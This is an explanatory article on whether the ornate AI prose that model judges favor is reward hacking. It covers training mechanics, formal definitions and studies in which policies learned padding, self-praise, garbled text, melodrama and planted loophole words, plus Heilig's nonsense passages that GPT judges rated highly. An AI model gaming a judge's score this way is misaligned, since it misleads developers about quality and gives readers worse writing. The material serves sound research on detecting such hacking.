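# Does the AI prose that model judges favor exploit their flaws or please ordinary readers?

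## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and when chasing it counts as hacking

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Developers first train a model to imitate a large body of existing text. In further training, the model produces output, a grader scores it, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring output more likely. The number this training increases is called the *reward*. For stories, poems and essays, the grader is often another language model, called a *model judge*.

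Models trained this way often write in a recognizable style, either full of similes and striking phrases or extremely smooth. Critics call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the model has learned to do more of whatever raises the judge's score, whether or not it improves the writing. Others cite experiments in which ordinary readers rated AI poems and stories above human ones. They argue that if readers also like the result, the judge was right to score it highly.

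Both sides have evidence, but it is often about different readers and different prose. Knowing how the training works and what would count as hacking helps show where each side is right.

### From score to habit

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a typical version of the loop. The policy gets a story prompt and writes 16 different stories for it. The judge scores each one. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each score, which gives the story's *advantage*:

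advantage of a story = its reward − the mean reward of its group

Next the program adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make stories with a positive advantage more likely and stories with a negative advantage less likely. Then it starts again with new prompts. Baldo and colleagues ran 200 rounds of 512 stories each, so the judge graded about 100,000 stories in one training run. That volume is the main reason for using a model as the judge.

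In an invented example, four stories score 5, 6, 6 and 9. Subtracting the mean of 6.5 gives advantages of −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +2.5. The story that scored 9 has a tighter plot than the others and three similes in its opening paragraph. The calculation doesn't distinguish which feature raised the score, so training makes both a little more likely. Over thousands of stories, features that regularly accompany above-average scores build up in the policy, while the rest tend to cancel out. The policy thus picks up the judge's preferences, including ones the developers never noticed.

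The judge can take several forms. A *preference reward model* is a language model retrained to output a single number. Its training data are pairs of texts in which people preferred one to the other, and the fitting rule is

probability that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A text that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead should win about 88%. Other developers skip the retraining and hand an off-the-shelf model a written rubric. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade stories on six merits and ten faults, plus a catch-all bonus and penalty, at a cost of about $60 for the whole run. A judge may also just pick the better of two stories. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for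 Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on verdicts of that kind. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and threw the pair out when the two verdicts cancelled.

Many developers also limit how far the policy can change to raise its score. The usual method, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, is a penalty that grows as the policy's output drifts away from that of a reference model. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the drift makes the output better or worse.

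### Grading with an answer key and without one

Researchers can count a judge's mistakes in mathematics, where the correct answers are known. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) took 471 math problems and gave judges junk in place of solutions, such as a lone opening brace or the bare words "Thought process:". Any junk marked correct was a false positive. One judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems, while another accepted each of the 14 kinds of junk on at most 0.4%. During training, a separate checker compared the policy's answers with the answer key but didn't affect the policy's reward. Lyu and colleagues could therefore see, at any step, how much of the rising score came from solved problems and how much from junk.

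The researchers could also predict which junk pattern would spread first by multiplying how often the policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. They included the first rate because a flaw in the judge matters only if the policy sometimes writes text that triggers it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest product spread first.

Nobody can draw up the same table for stories. A false positive would be a story that the judge scored 9 but that deserved a 5, and there is no answer key for what a story deserves. Researchers therefore use a substitute for the key, usually another model. Baldo and colleagues estimated true story quality with a benchmark scored by a different language model, GLM 5.2. Raychev and colleagues trained a large "Gold" evaluator on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one.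 The evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs held back from its training. They caution that this result is for stories people wrote and may not carry over to what a policy writes after long training.

These substitutes are reasonable, and the researchers are open about them, but they limit what the experiments can show. When a policy's score rises on one model and falls on another, there is good reason to suspect that the policy is exploiting a quirk of the first model, since a quirk peculiar to one judge should not raise the score on the other. This disagreement does not establish that any reader is worse off, and the comparison would miss a weakness that both models share.

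### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It involves a *proxy*, the score used in training, and a *true reward*, what the developers actually want. The pair is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy still leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks an outcome the owner likes less above one the owner likes more, so it is safe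 in this narrow sense.

The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two scores is constant. No judge of fiction will meet that standard. Calling a story judge hackable therefore tells us little, and it matters more whether a particular policy has in fact gone wrong.

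*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by two conditions, both of which refer to a *base policy*, the model as it was before this round of training.

1. On the base policy's ordinary output, the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation. Texts that score higher also tend to be better.
2. After training on the proxy, the policy's true reward is lower than the base policy's was.

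One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because faster traffic normally means shorter trips. But a policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, which let cars already on the highway move faster while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

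The correlation condition separates reward hacking from a bad choice of proxy. If a developer trained a policy on the reverse of what readers want, readers would hate the result, but the fault would lie in the developer's choice of proxy, and the policy would not have exploited anything. The two problems also need different remedies. When a real correlation has broken down under optimization pressure, it helps to keep the policy close to the base model, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward that depends on the strength of the correlation. If there was never a correlation, staying close to the base model cannot preserve one, so the developer needs another judge.

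For prose, judges' scores may correlate only weakly with human preferences. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), general-purpose language models choosing between two pieces of writing matched the human preference 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Specialized reward models averaged 58.2%. Results varied widely, with the best reward model reaching 81.8% in English, and they apply to 2025 models. Still, anyone who claims that a policy is hacking a literary judge should first check that the judge matched the preferences of the readers in question to begin with.

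Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their definition on a language model, and they too needed a stand-in for the true reward, so they used a larger reward model. The score it gave fell from 16.37 for the base policy to 9.16 for a policy trained on a smaller reward model without regularization. They did not train a policy on the larger model because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization.

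### The judge's score in three parts

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

Noise is random variation in the judge's score from one grading to the next. Bias is the part of the score that varies systematically with something other than quality, such as length, flattery or particular words the judge favors. Hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while the average true reward stays level or falls.

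Wang and colleagues planted a bias themselves, so they could track it separately from the rest of the reward. They started with an ordinary judge's score and added half a point whenever a second judge found one chosen feature, such as praise of the answer within the answer. They used the ordinary judge's score as their working measure of quality, since they regard the true reward as unobservable.

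Prose poses a further difficulty because the true reward depends on what the developer wants. The bias is what remains of the judge's score after subtracting the true reward and the noise, so no one can calculate it until someone defines the true reward. If one developer wants stories that lay readers enjoy and another wants stories that a fiction editor would admire, they will calculate different biases for the same judge and the same stories. If a third developer declared the judge's own opinion to be the goal, the bias would be zero and hacking would be impossible by definition. The preference that a score is meant to represent is the *target*, and reward hacking means raising the reward without satisfying the target any better.

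Even the question put to the judge affects what gets rewarded. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), small language models chose between a story and a shuffled copy of it. Two models that had only learned to imitate text picked the intact story as "more creative" 95% and 88% of the time. After further training, one version of one of these models chose the shuffled text 60% of the time. One possible explanation is that a trained judge can treat "creative" as meaning "unusual", which would favor shuffled text.

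*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for medical and scientific answers, bias can also enter in more than one way. The judge may misapply its rubric, or it may faithfully apply a rubric that leaves out something important. If a rubric asks for fresh imagery, a judge that gives credit for a garbled metaphor has made an error that a better judge would avoid. But if a page contains nine metaphors that really are fresh, a better judge will award the same points, because whoever wrote the rubric failed to limit their number.

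### One story, made more ornate twice

The following numbers are invented. A policy writes a plain story, then a more ornate version after some training, and a still more ornate one after further training. The judge, lay readers (people without literary training) and experts (people with professional or graduate training in writing or criticism) all rate the three versions on the same ten-point scale, with enough ratings that the noise averages out.

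| Change in rating | Model judge | Lay readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to ornate | +2.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Ornate to very ornate | +0.8 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Plain to very ornate | +2.8 | −0.3 | −3.5 |

When the policy moves from plain to ornate prose, the judge's score rises by 2 points. If lay readers are the target, the true reward rises by 0.6 and the other 1.4 points are bias. The judge overstates the improvement more than threefold, but this isn't hacking, because lay readers do like the story better. If experts are the target, the true reward falls by 2, so the bias is +4. That is hacking, provided that the judge and the experts tended to agree about the policy's stories before training. They may well have, since both could prefer coherent stories.

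The push from ornate to very ornate is hacking whichever group is the target. Lay readers lose their earlier gain and end up 0.3 below where they started, and experts fall further still. The judge's score still rises by 0.8, less than the earlier gain of 2, so training will keep pushing in the same direction.

The definitions can disagree in cases close to this one. If the second push had lowered lay readers' ratings by only 0.4, the ratings would still have ended 0.2 above those for the plain story. The push would still be hacking under Wang and colleagues' definition, because the score rose while the ratings fell. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition it would not be, because readers would still be better off than with the base policy.

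So whether a judge's favorite feature is a hack can depend on how much of the feature there is. An experiment in which lay readers enjoy moderately ornate stories doesn't show whether they would enjoy the stories produced after another thousand rounds of training. An expert's dislike of the moderate version doesn't show that the policy has failed lay readers, either. Which group the policy should aim to please is a separate question that ratings can't settle.

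### Ornate is not the same as polished

*Ornate* prose is dense with figures of speech, rare words and striking phrases. *Polished* prose is fluent and clear, and it can be plain. People who argue about AI writing often confuse the two and so treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

Measurements show that purple prose and amateurish writing can occur separately. Rajendhran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate stories for several faults, with separate scores for "purple prose" and "amateurish", on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher is worse. A small model trained simply to copy human stories scored 2.1 for purple prose and 19.5 for amateurishness, so its writing was plain and bad. The same small model trained by reward, POLARIS-9B, scored 14.5 and 5.3, so its writing was much more competent but heavily overwritten. GPT-5.4's own stories scored 6.8 and 2.0, but those scores deserve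 some caution because model judges can show *self-preference*, a tendency to score their own writing above other text of equal merit. The other two models' scores are enough to support the distinction.

A judge may also reward something that is neither. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked the model DeepSeek R1 to rate 30 texts. Clear, accurate news writing got about 6 out of 10, while passages by novelists such as Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf mostly got 9 or 10, so polish alone did not earn top marks. Neither did difficulty, since the news texts had a reading level of around grade 12, against grade 7 for the literary passages. Simplifying the vocabulary of famous passages lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while simplifying their structure lowered it by 2.8. These results are suggestive at best about literary quality, because the judge named the author or book in its written reasoning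 for four of the five literary texts and may have been scoring their reputation.

Readers' explanations show why the difference between polish and ornament matters to the dispute over hacking. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges tended to justify their choices by saying that a passage "flows well" or was easier to follow. One expert reader quoted in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) objected to ornament, rejecting an AI passage for its "overwrought language and imagery", including a simile about an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and praising the human writer's restraint. These readers need not disagree, because the lay judges might well have disliked the simile too, and the expert said nothing against clarity.

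So a study in which lay readers choose smooth AI prose doesn't show that they like ornate AI prose, and an expert's complaint about purple passages doesn't count against a model that writes cleanly. Some evidence involves both polish and ornament. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identified a group of mostly lay readers whose preferences were associated with varied vocabulary, complex sentences and readability. Varied vocabulary is closer to ornament and readability to polish, so these effects have to be separated before either side can use such a result.

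### Which ratings to set side by side

Most of the evidence on AI prose comes from comparing two sets of ratings, and each kind of comparison fills in a different part of the table above.

Comparing a model judge's scores with lay readers' ratings shows whether a feature that raises the score also pleases those readers. The comparison works best when both rate the same texts, since verdicts on different stories can differ simply because the stories do. If the scores and the lay ratings rise together, raising the score doesn't count as hacking when the goal is to please lay readers, at least over the range tested.

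Comparing lay readers with experts shows whether a developer needs to decide whose taste should count, which is necessary only where the groups disagree. They disagree about the move from plain to ornate prose, so a training run that makes prose more ornate succeeds by one group's standard but counts as hacking by the other's.

A reader's first impression may differ from their considered view, so it matters when they give the rating. An *eyeball kick*, a flashy phrase that grabs attention, may lift a rating made straight after a quick read and then look empty on a second reading. A single reading can also hide repetition. Baldo and colleagues point out that a reply beginning with "Okay" is harmless, but a model that begins most of its replies that way has a problem. Someone who rates one reply can't see this, just as someone who rates one story with a lovely closing image can't tell that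 the model ends every story that way. A lay rating of +0.6 after a single reading therefore rules out hacking only if the developer's goal is to please people who read one story, once.

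## What models learn when a judge's score trains them to write

Several teams have trained models on a judge's score and reported what the models learned to write. Some of it, such as garbled text, would please no reader, but much of the rest, such as long stories and dramatic dialogue, might please some. The teams seldom asked people to compare writing from before and after training, so these runs are better evidence of what judges reward than of whether the writing got worse for readers.

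### Padding, self-praise and gibberish

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B to answer writing requests, mostly in Chinese, using two judges. One was a preference reward model, which gives each text a single number. The other compared two texts, wrote a critique and then scored both. The model trained with the second judge is also called Writing-Zero.

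The team then evaluated the answers on an internal creative-writing test and measured how much of each answer was the model's explanation of its own text.

| Model | Mean length of answer | Mean length of added explanation | Explanation as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the single-number judge | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Writing-Zero, trained on the comparing judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Trained only on example answers | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

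Jia and colleagues don't say whether these lengths are in characters, tokens (the word fragments that models process) or some other unit, so the proportions are more useful than the totals. The shares are correct only if the length of the answer includes the explanation. In that case, explanation accounts for about 60% of the difference in length between the first two models.

The paper's sample outputs, from a second pair of policies that started from the example-trained model, show what the explanations look like. When asked for a message comforting a friend after a breakup through food metaphors, without mentioning the breakup, the policy trained on the single-number judge wrote the message and then added an analysis of how well it balanced empathy and boundaries. The policy trained on the comparing judge wrote only the message. But both policies added notes on their design choices when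 asked for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years.

Someone who asks for a card might find such notes useful, but the friend who receives it would not want them. The same applies to length, since some people who ask for a caption would like five to choose from.

Jia and colleagues noticed that the policy they had trained from the raw Qwen model on the single-number judge sometimes produced largely unreadable text. Yet the same policy scored 8.87 on WritingBench, an automatically scored writing benchmark, which was higher than any other model in the comparison. WritingBench was not the judge used in training, so even a separate automatic score did not expose the problem.

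The team's own evaluation model, built from human annotations, was harder to exploit. It scored this policy at 2.83, Writing-Zero at 3.84, and the raw Qwen model the policy started from at 1.23. Because the policy still improved on this stricter measure, the run would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the policy to finish below its starting point. The raw model is a low bar, though, because it hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

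Surprisingly, the single-number judge was the more accurate of the two, picking the text people preferred in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, against 57.5% for the comparing judge. One possible reason its accuracy didn't carry over to training is that such tests use existing texts, while training pushes a policy toward writing the judge has never encountered. The comparing judge's instructions also penalized unnecessary information, which may have discouraged padding. The two runs used different training algorithms too, so the comparing judge may not be the only reason for the better result.

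Human raters assessed only the policies that started from the example-trained model. Across 166 requests, they preferred the policy trained on the comparing judge to its starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and called the rest ties. When they compared the same policy with the one trained on the single-number judge, they preferred it 28 times, preferred the other 18 times and called 120 ties. Raters with no real preference would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. Jia and colleagues don't say who the raters were or whether they knew which model wrote what. They also report no human comparison between the single-number policy and its starting model, so we don't know whether people thought the padding had made its answers worse.

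### Fifteen faults in one story-writing run

Baldo and colleagues produced a much longer list of faults, with dates. Their judge was a preference reward model for stories. Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 read 32 recent stories, each labeled as scoring above or below the average for its prompt, and looked for flaws in the higher-scoring ones. If it found the same flaw in stories from at least two prompts, it could write a penalty that took half a point of reward from any later story with that flaw.

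The table below lists all the penalties from the run. The last column is a judgment based on the descriptions, since nobody tested these faults individually on readers.

| Step | Fault | Would any reader want it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but is circular or contradictory | Perhaps, on a quick read |
| 15 | Garbled fragments, such as malformed words and stray foreign characters | No |
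| 25 | Stories well over 2,000 words, with extra scenes and vignettes | Yes, those who like long stories |
| 30 | A series of confrontations that repeat the same beat | Perhaps, as in serial adventure fiction |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to planetary or cosmic scale | Yes, some fantasy readers |
| 45 | Repeated epilogues and jumps forward in time (a revised version of the length penalty from step 25) | Yes, those who want to know what happened next |
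| 50 | Sentimental summing-up after the climax, ending on a poetic line | Yes, some |
| 55 | Characters who lecture each other on philosophy | Yes, some |
| 85 | A whole society invented as an allegory for one emotional lesson | Yes, some |
| 90 | A line from the prompt repeated as a refrain | Yes, in moderation |
| 95 | An opponent who is won over by one short speech | Perhaps, for a comforting ending |
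| 100 | A plot that turns into the history of a movement or institution | Few |
| 110 | Characters or things whose names change partway through | No |
| 135 | A twist showing that the hero's harmful act secretly saved lives | Yes, some |
| 175 | System logs, ledgers or classified files inserted in the story | Yes, some |
| 180 | Revelation after revelation with no pause | Yes, some thriller readers |

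Only the garbled fragments and the changing names are plainly useless to everyone, but the judge may not have rewarded even these flaws themselves. A long story with a garbled phrase could score well because of its length, and training would then reinforce the garbling along with the length. At the least, the judge didn't deduct enough for the garbling to prevent this.

Most of the other faults are familiar devices taken too far. Bram Stoker told *Dracula* largely through letters and diaries, and plenty of popular novels have an epilogue. Readers who enjoy one epilogue may still tire of a third, so the list doesn't settle whether the judge's taste differs from ordinary readers' taste.

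Very little on the list is ornate prose. The hollow dialogue and the poetic closing line come closest. The rest concerns plot, length and sentiment, so in this run the judge's score seems to have encouraged melodrama more than purple sentences. But GLM 5.2 may have flagged padding more readily than excess similes, because its instructions listed length inflation and formulaic openings as typical tricks and excluded "neutral style".

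A fault may also have been present for some time before the date it was listed, because GLM 5.2 could add at most one penalty at each check. The penalties also changed the policy as training went on, so some later faults may have spread only because earlier ones were being penalized.

Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy without penalties. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its private reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Someone who asks for a domestic drama doesn't want a space story, even though many people enjoy them.

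In the run without penalties, the judge's score kept rising throughout, while the score on a separate story benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, which could have favored the run with penalties but can't explain the fall in the run without them. In a parallel experiment on counseling replies, the team repeated the scoring with two other models and found the same pattern. They report no such check for stories and no human ratings of them, so the evidence for the decline comes only from GLM 5.2's scores.

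The counseling experiment also suggests that correcting a judge's known mistakes may not be enough. The team added to the judge's training data about 15,000 pairs of replies chosen to teach it to disfavor the faults they had found. The new judge was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs, and the policy still learned to exploit it, mostly through different faults.

### What happens when researchers plant the flaw

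In both of these studies, the researchers had to infer from the output which features the judge was rewarding. Wang and colleagues planted a bias by choosing a feature to reward, so they knew what it was. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and health questions, so their experiments show how a bias spreads but not how it affects fiction.

The team tested four features on each kind of task: particular words, a fixed layout, warm or blessing phrases, and self-praise. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the biased score had diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the feature had also become common among top-scoring answers.

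Six of the eight combinations led to hacking, at very different times:

| Planted feature | Instruction tasks: start of hacking | Odds ratio | Health questions: start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm phrases | None | – | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Fixed layout | Step 301 | 0.86 | None | – |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 460 | 0.57 |

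The odds ratio helps explain the timing. Wang and colleagues took answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and split them into those the ordinary judge scored above 0.5 and the rest. They then calculated

odds ratio = odds of the feature among good answers ÷ odds of the feature among the rest

A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both groups. Self-praise, at 0.53 and 0.57, was much rarer in good answers. Within each kind of task, features with higher ratios spread sooner. This makes sense because training reinforces features that tend to appear in good answers, so the planted bonus adds to a habit that is already growing. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus first has to offset their low scores.

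Six runs are not many, but the same logic could apply to fiction. If a policy's better drafts already contain more metaphors, and the judge overrates metaphor, the policy should quickly learn to use too many. The problem would be hard to spot at first, because the stories really would be improving.

The two combinations without hacking may have shown none because the policy rarely produced those features on its own. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding in mathematics, where a judge's flaw mattered only if the policy sometimes wrote text that triggered it. The policy also learned the fixed layout more slowly because it was harder to produce. When the researchers asked the model for each feature directly, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

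The planted biases seemed to harm general writing ability, but part of the harm came from the training itself. The original model scored 4.5 on WritingBench, and the six hacked versions scored between 3.3 and 4.0. Training without a planted bias also lowered the score, to 4.4 after training on the instruction tasks and 4.1 after training on the health questions. The training itself could therefore account for most of the loss in two of the three versions hacked on the health questions. Jia and colleagues' gibberish-prone policy got the top score on WritingBench, so small differences on this benchmark deserve little weight.

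Five of the authors labeled 120 answers by how visible the planted feature was, without knowing the answers' scores or training stage, and they largely agreed. They didn't say which answers they preferred, so the exercise can't show whether readers would mind the feature. Many people might welcome a warm closing line in reply to a health question.

### A judge that improved short greetings

The best evidence that training on a judge can please people comes from a modest task, writing Chinese greetings for festivals and personal occasions. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model to write these greetings, using a language model as the judge. To develop the judge's instructions, the team had one model write subtly bad greetings while a second tried to detect them, and both revised their strategies after mistakes. The team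 also corrected the second model with greetings already labeled good or bad. The judge then used the second model's final instructions to score each new greeting 1 or 0.

Human evaluators scored greetings from before and after training, and so did the judge. The table shows the percentage that passed.

| Occasion | Judge, before | Judge, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
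| Popular, such as Chinese New Year | 56.0 | 96.6 | 57.6 | 95.0 |
| Ordinary, such as buying a new car | 52.8 | 93.4 | 53.8 | 92.4 |

For popular occasions, the judge's pass rate rose by 40.6 points and the human pass rate by 37.4. For ordinary occasions, they rose by 40.6 and 38.6. So the judge's pass rate overstated the improvement by two or three points, but nearly all of it was real by the evaluators' standard. This isn't reward hacking, because the human pass rate rose almost as much as the judge's.

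A model trained only on example greetings, without a judge, passed 90.0% and 86.2% of the time with the human evaluators. Training on the judge raised those rates by 5.0 and 6.2 points. Training with a preference reward model also worked well when it started from the example-trained model, but it didn't settle when it started from the original model.

Two features of the task may have protected it. The team capped the length of each greeting, which limited padding. The judge also scored greetings pass or fail, so one that already passed gained nothing from another metaphor, whereas each added flourish can raise a numerical score a little. Wei and colleagues didn't test either explanation, and a greeting is very different from a short story.

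The evaluators were 22 native Chinese speakers with graduate-level education, a mix of full-time employees and interns. They worked separately from the research team, but the paper doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each greeting. They were trained to score greetings, but the paper doesn't mention any literary training, so they aren't clearly lay readers or experts.

The evaluators also followed a rubric rather than simply reporting how much they enjoyed each greeting. They scored it from 1 to 3 on five qualities, and it passed if its weighted average reached 2. Creativity, which included unique metaphors, counted for 30%. Suppose a greeting scores 2 for language, emotion and cultural fit but 1 for content. It averages 1.9 and fails if it gets a 2 for creativity, but averages 2.2 and passes if it gets a 3. One fresh metaphor could make that difference, and an evaluator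 following the rubric would give credit for it even if they would have preferred a plainer greeting.

### When the rubric asks for ornament

This suggests that the people who wrote the scoring rubric may have asked for ornate prose, which would be a third explanation for why AI writes it, besides a flaw in the judge and the taste of readers.

Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, gives an extreme example. One rubric has a criterion called "Lexical Opulence", whose top grade requires rare vocabulary throughout: "Every noun is adorned, every verb embellished." Another criterion, "Syntactical Labyrinth", gives its top grade to sentences that wind through clauses, asides and heavy punctuation. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4 the rubric and asked it to review the photography in the animated film *Zootopia* and maximize its score. The review compared the images to "a baroque garden tended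 by caffeinated horticulturists".

The model that produced this text received instructions but no further training. Its output still shows that a model can write extravagantly by following a rubric correctly. Training a model on such a rubric would reward the same extravagance.

Gallego was studying a different kind of reward hacking. He added a hidden note to rubrics promising a perfect score to any text that contained an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant". Across five models, an average of 59% of first attempts included the planted word. Gallego then had each model critique its own text and rewrite the rubric, after which only 3.2% of new texts included the word.

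In the *Zootopia* example, the rewritten rubric dropped the hidden note but still called for florid language, intricate sentences and an abundance of metaphor. Claude had treated the planted word as a loophole and the ornate style as the purpose of the task, which is a reasonable reading of what it was given. Another Claude model scored the quality of the texts, and Gallego reports no ratings by human readers, so the example doesn't show whether anyone would enjoy the review.

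This explanation doesn't fit every run, because the single-number judges that Jia and colleagues and Baldo and colleagues used had no written rubric. Those judges learned from people's choices between texts, so a push toward length or drama could reflect what those people liked or an error in what the judge learned from their choices. Where there is a written rubric, researchers could test the explanation directly by deleting the lines that ask for ornament and having the same judge score the same texts again. If ornate texts lost their advantage, the rubric was responsible, and if they kept it, the preference came from the judge itself.

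## Nonsense sentences that GPT models rated as literature

Christoph Heilig tested what OpenAI's GPT models prefer by keeping their instructions the same and changing the text they judged. He added literary-sounding words to a plain passage until it no longer made sense, and the models rated the nonsense higher than the plain version. This is strong evidence of a flaw in the models as judges, but weaker evidence about how people would rate the same sentences or how GPT-5 learned to write fiction.

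### A man, some rain and a surveillance camera

Heilig is a theologian who leads a research group on early Christian stories at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, according to LMU's *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025). He published his first experiment in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and another in March 2026.

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a story in The Star from the news agency AFP, describes the later experiment. Heilig started with three flat sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models rated each version out of 10 for literary quality, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

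The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. GPT gave a high rating to one that read "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", followed by a fragment about photons whispering prayers. (Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods in Wagner's opera, and the eschaton is the end of the world.)

Heilig found the same preference in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. It persisted when he turned on their "reasoning" features, which make a model work through a problem in writing before it answers. When he asked GPT to evaluate an argument, adding nonsense to it sometimes made the verdict more favorable and sometimes less.

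The Star doesn't report individual scores, the number of repetitions or any comparison with human readers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The size matters because it would be a much bigger problem if the models rated nonsense above good fiction than if they only rated it above three dull sentences.

### Why nonsense makes a good test

Heilig's method partly makes up for the lack of an answer key for stories by checking only whether a score moves in the right direction after an edit. An edit that makes a passage worse for every group of readers a developer might want to please should lower its score. If the score rises, the judge has made a mistake.

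Removing a passage's meaning is a good candidate for such an edit. Lay readers and experts may disagree about how many similes a story needs, but nearly all of them want to understand what is happening. The method resembles Lyu and colleagues' use of junk solutions in mathematics.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, though, because a lone opening brace has no merit as a solution, while Heilig's edits may have added something readers value. They made the passage nonsensical, but they also added images and unusual words to a very dull text. Someone asked only about literary quality might reasonably prefer a strange image to "It was raining."

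To separate these effects, a researcher would need a third kind of text, ornate but meaningful, such as "Rain ran down the man's collar while the camera on the corner turned its black eye to follow him." The table below gives invented scores from three possible judges.

| Text | Judge that marks nonsense down | Judge that ignores meaning | Judge that prefers nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, makes sense | 4 | 4 | 4 |
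| Ornate, makes sense | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ornate nonsense | 7 | 8 | 9 |

All three judges rate the nonsense well above the plain text, so any of them would produce the result that Heilig reported, but they would affect training very differently. The judge that marks nonsense down would push a policy toward ornate stories that make sense, because those score highest. The judge that ignores meaning would not reward coherence, which might gradually decline. Only the judge that favors nonsense would actively train the policy to write it.

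If GPT's scores kept rising as the versions became more far-fetched, that would point toward the last of these judges, but each step also added imagery. A cleaner test would keep the words and change only their order. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, at least one judge failed that test on shuffled stories, but it was a much smaller model than GPT-5 and was given a different question.

The wording of the request could also explain some of Heilig's result. Asking a model to rate sentences for literary quality implies that someone wrote them as literature, and plenty of published poetry is just as hard to paraphrase. After August, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognize them. Newer models may instead have learned about his phrases from the web,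 or interpreted them as experimental writing. If the models were recognizing particular phrases, lower scores for those phrases would be weak evidence about their general taste, and a fair test would need new phrases.

The experiment with arguments is harder to explain this way, since a chain of reasoning isn't a poem. Gibberish could reasonably lower an argument's score, but there is no good reason for it to raise the score, so the cases where nonsense helped are more worrying.

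### What happens when researchers simplify good prose

Moëll took things away from famous prose, whereas Heilig had made plain prose stranger. He chose passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and rewrote each one by hand in six ways. DeepSeek R1 scored the originals and the rewrites in five separate runs, and a second reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ, scored them once.

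| Edit | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Common synonyms for sophisticated words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| No metaphors or sensory detail | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral prose without the author's voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler, more fragmented structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of the above | 5.64 | 3.80 |

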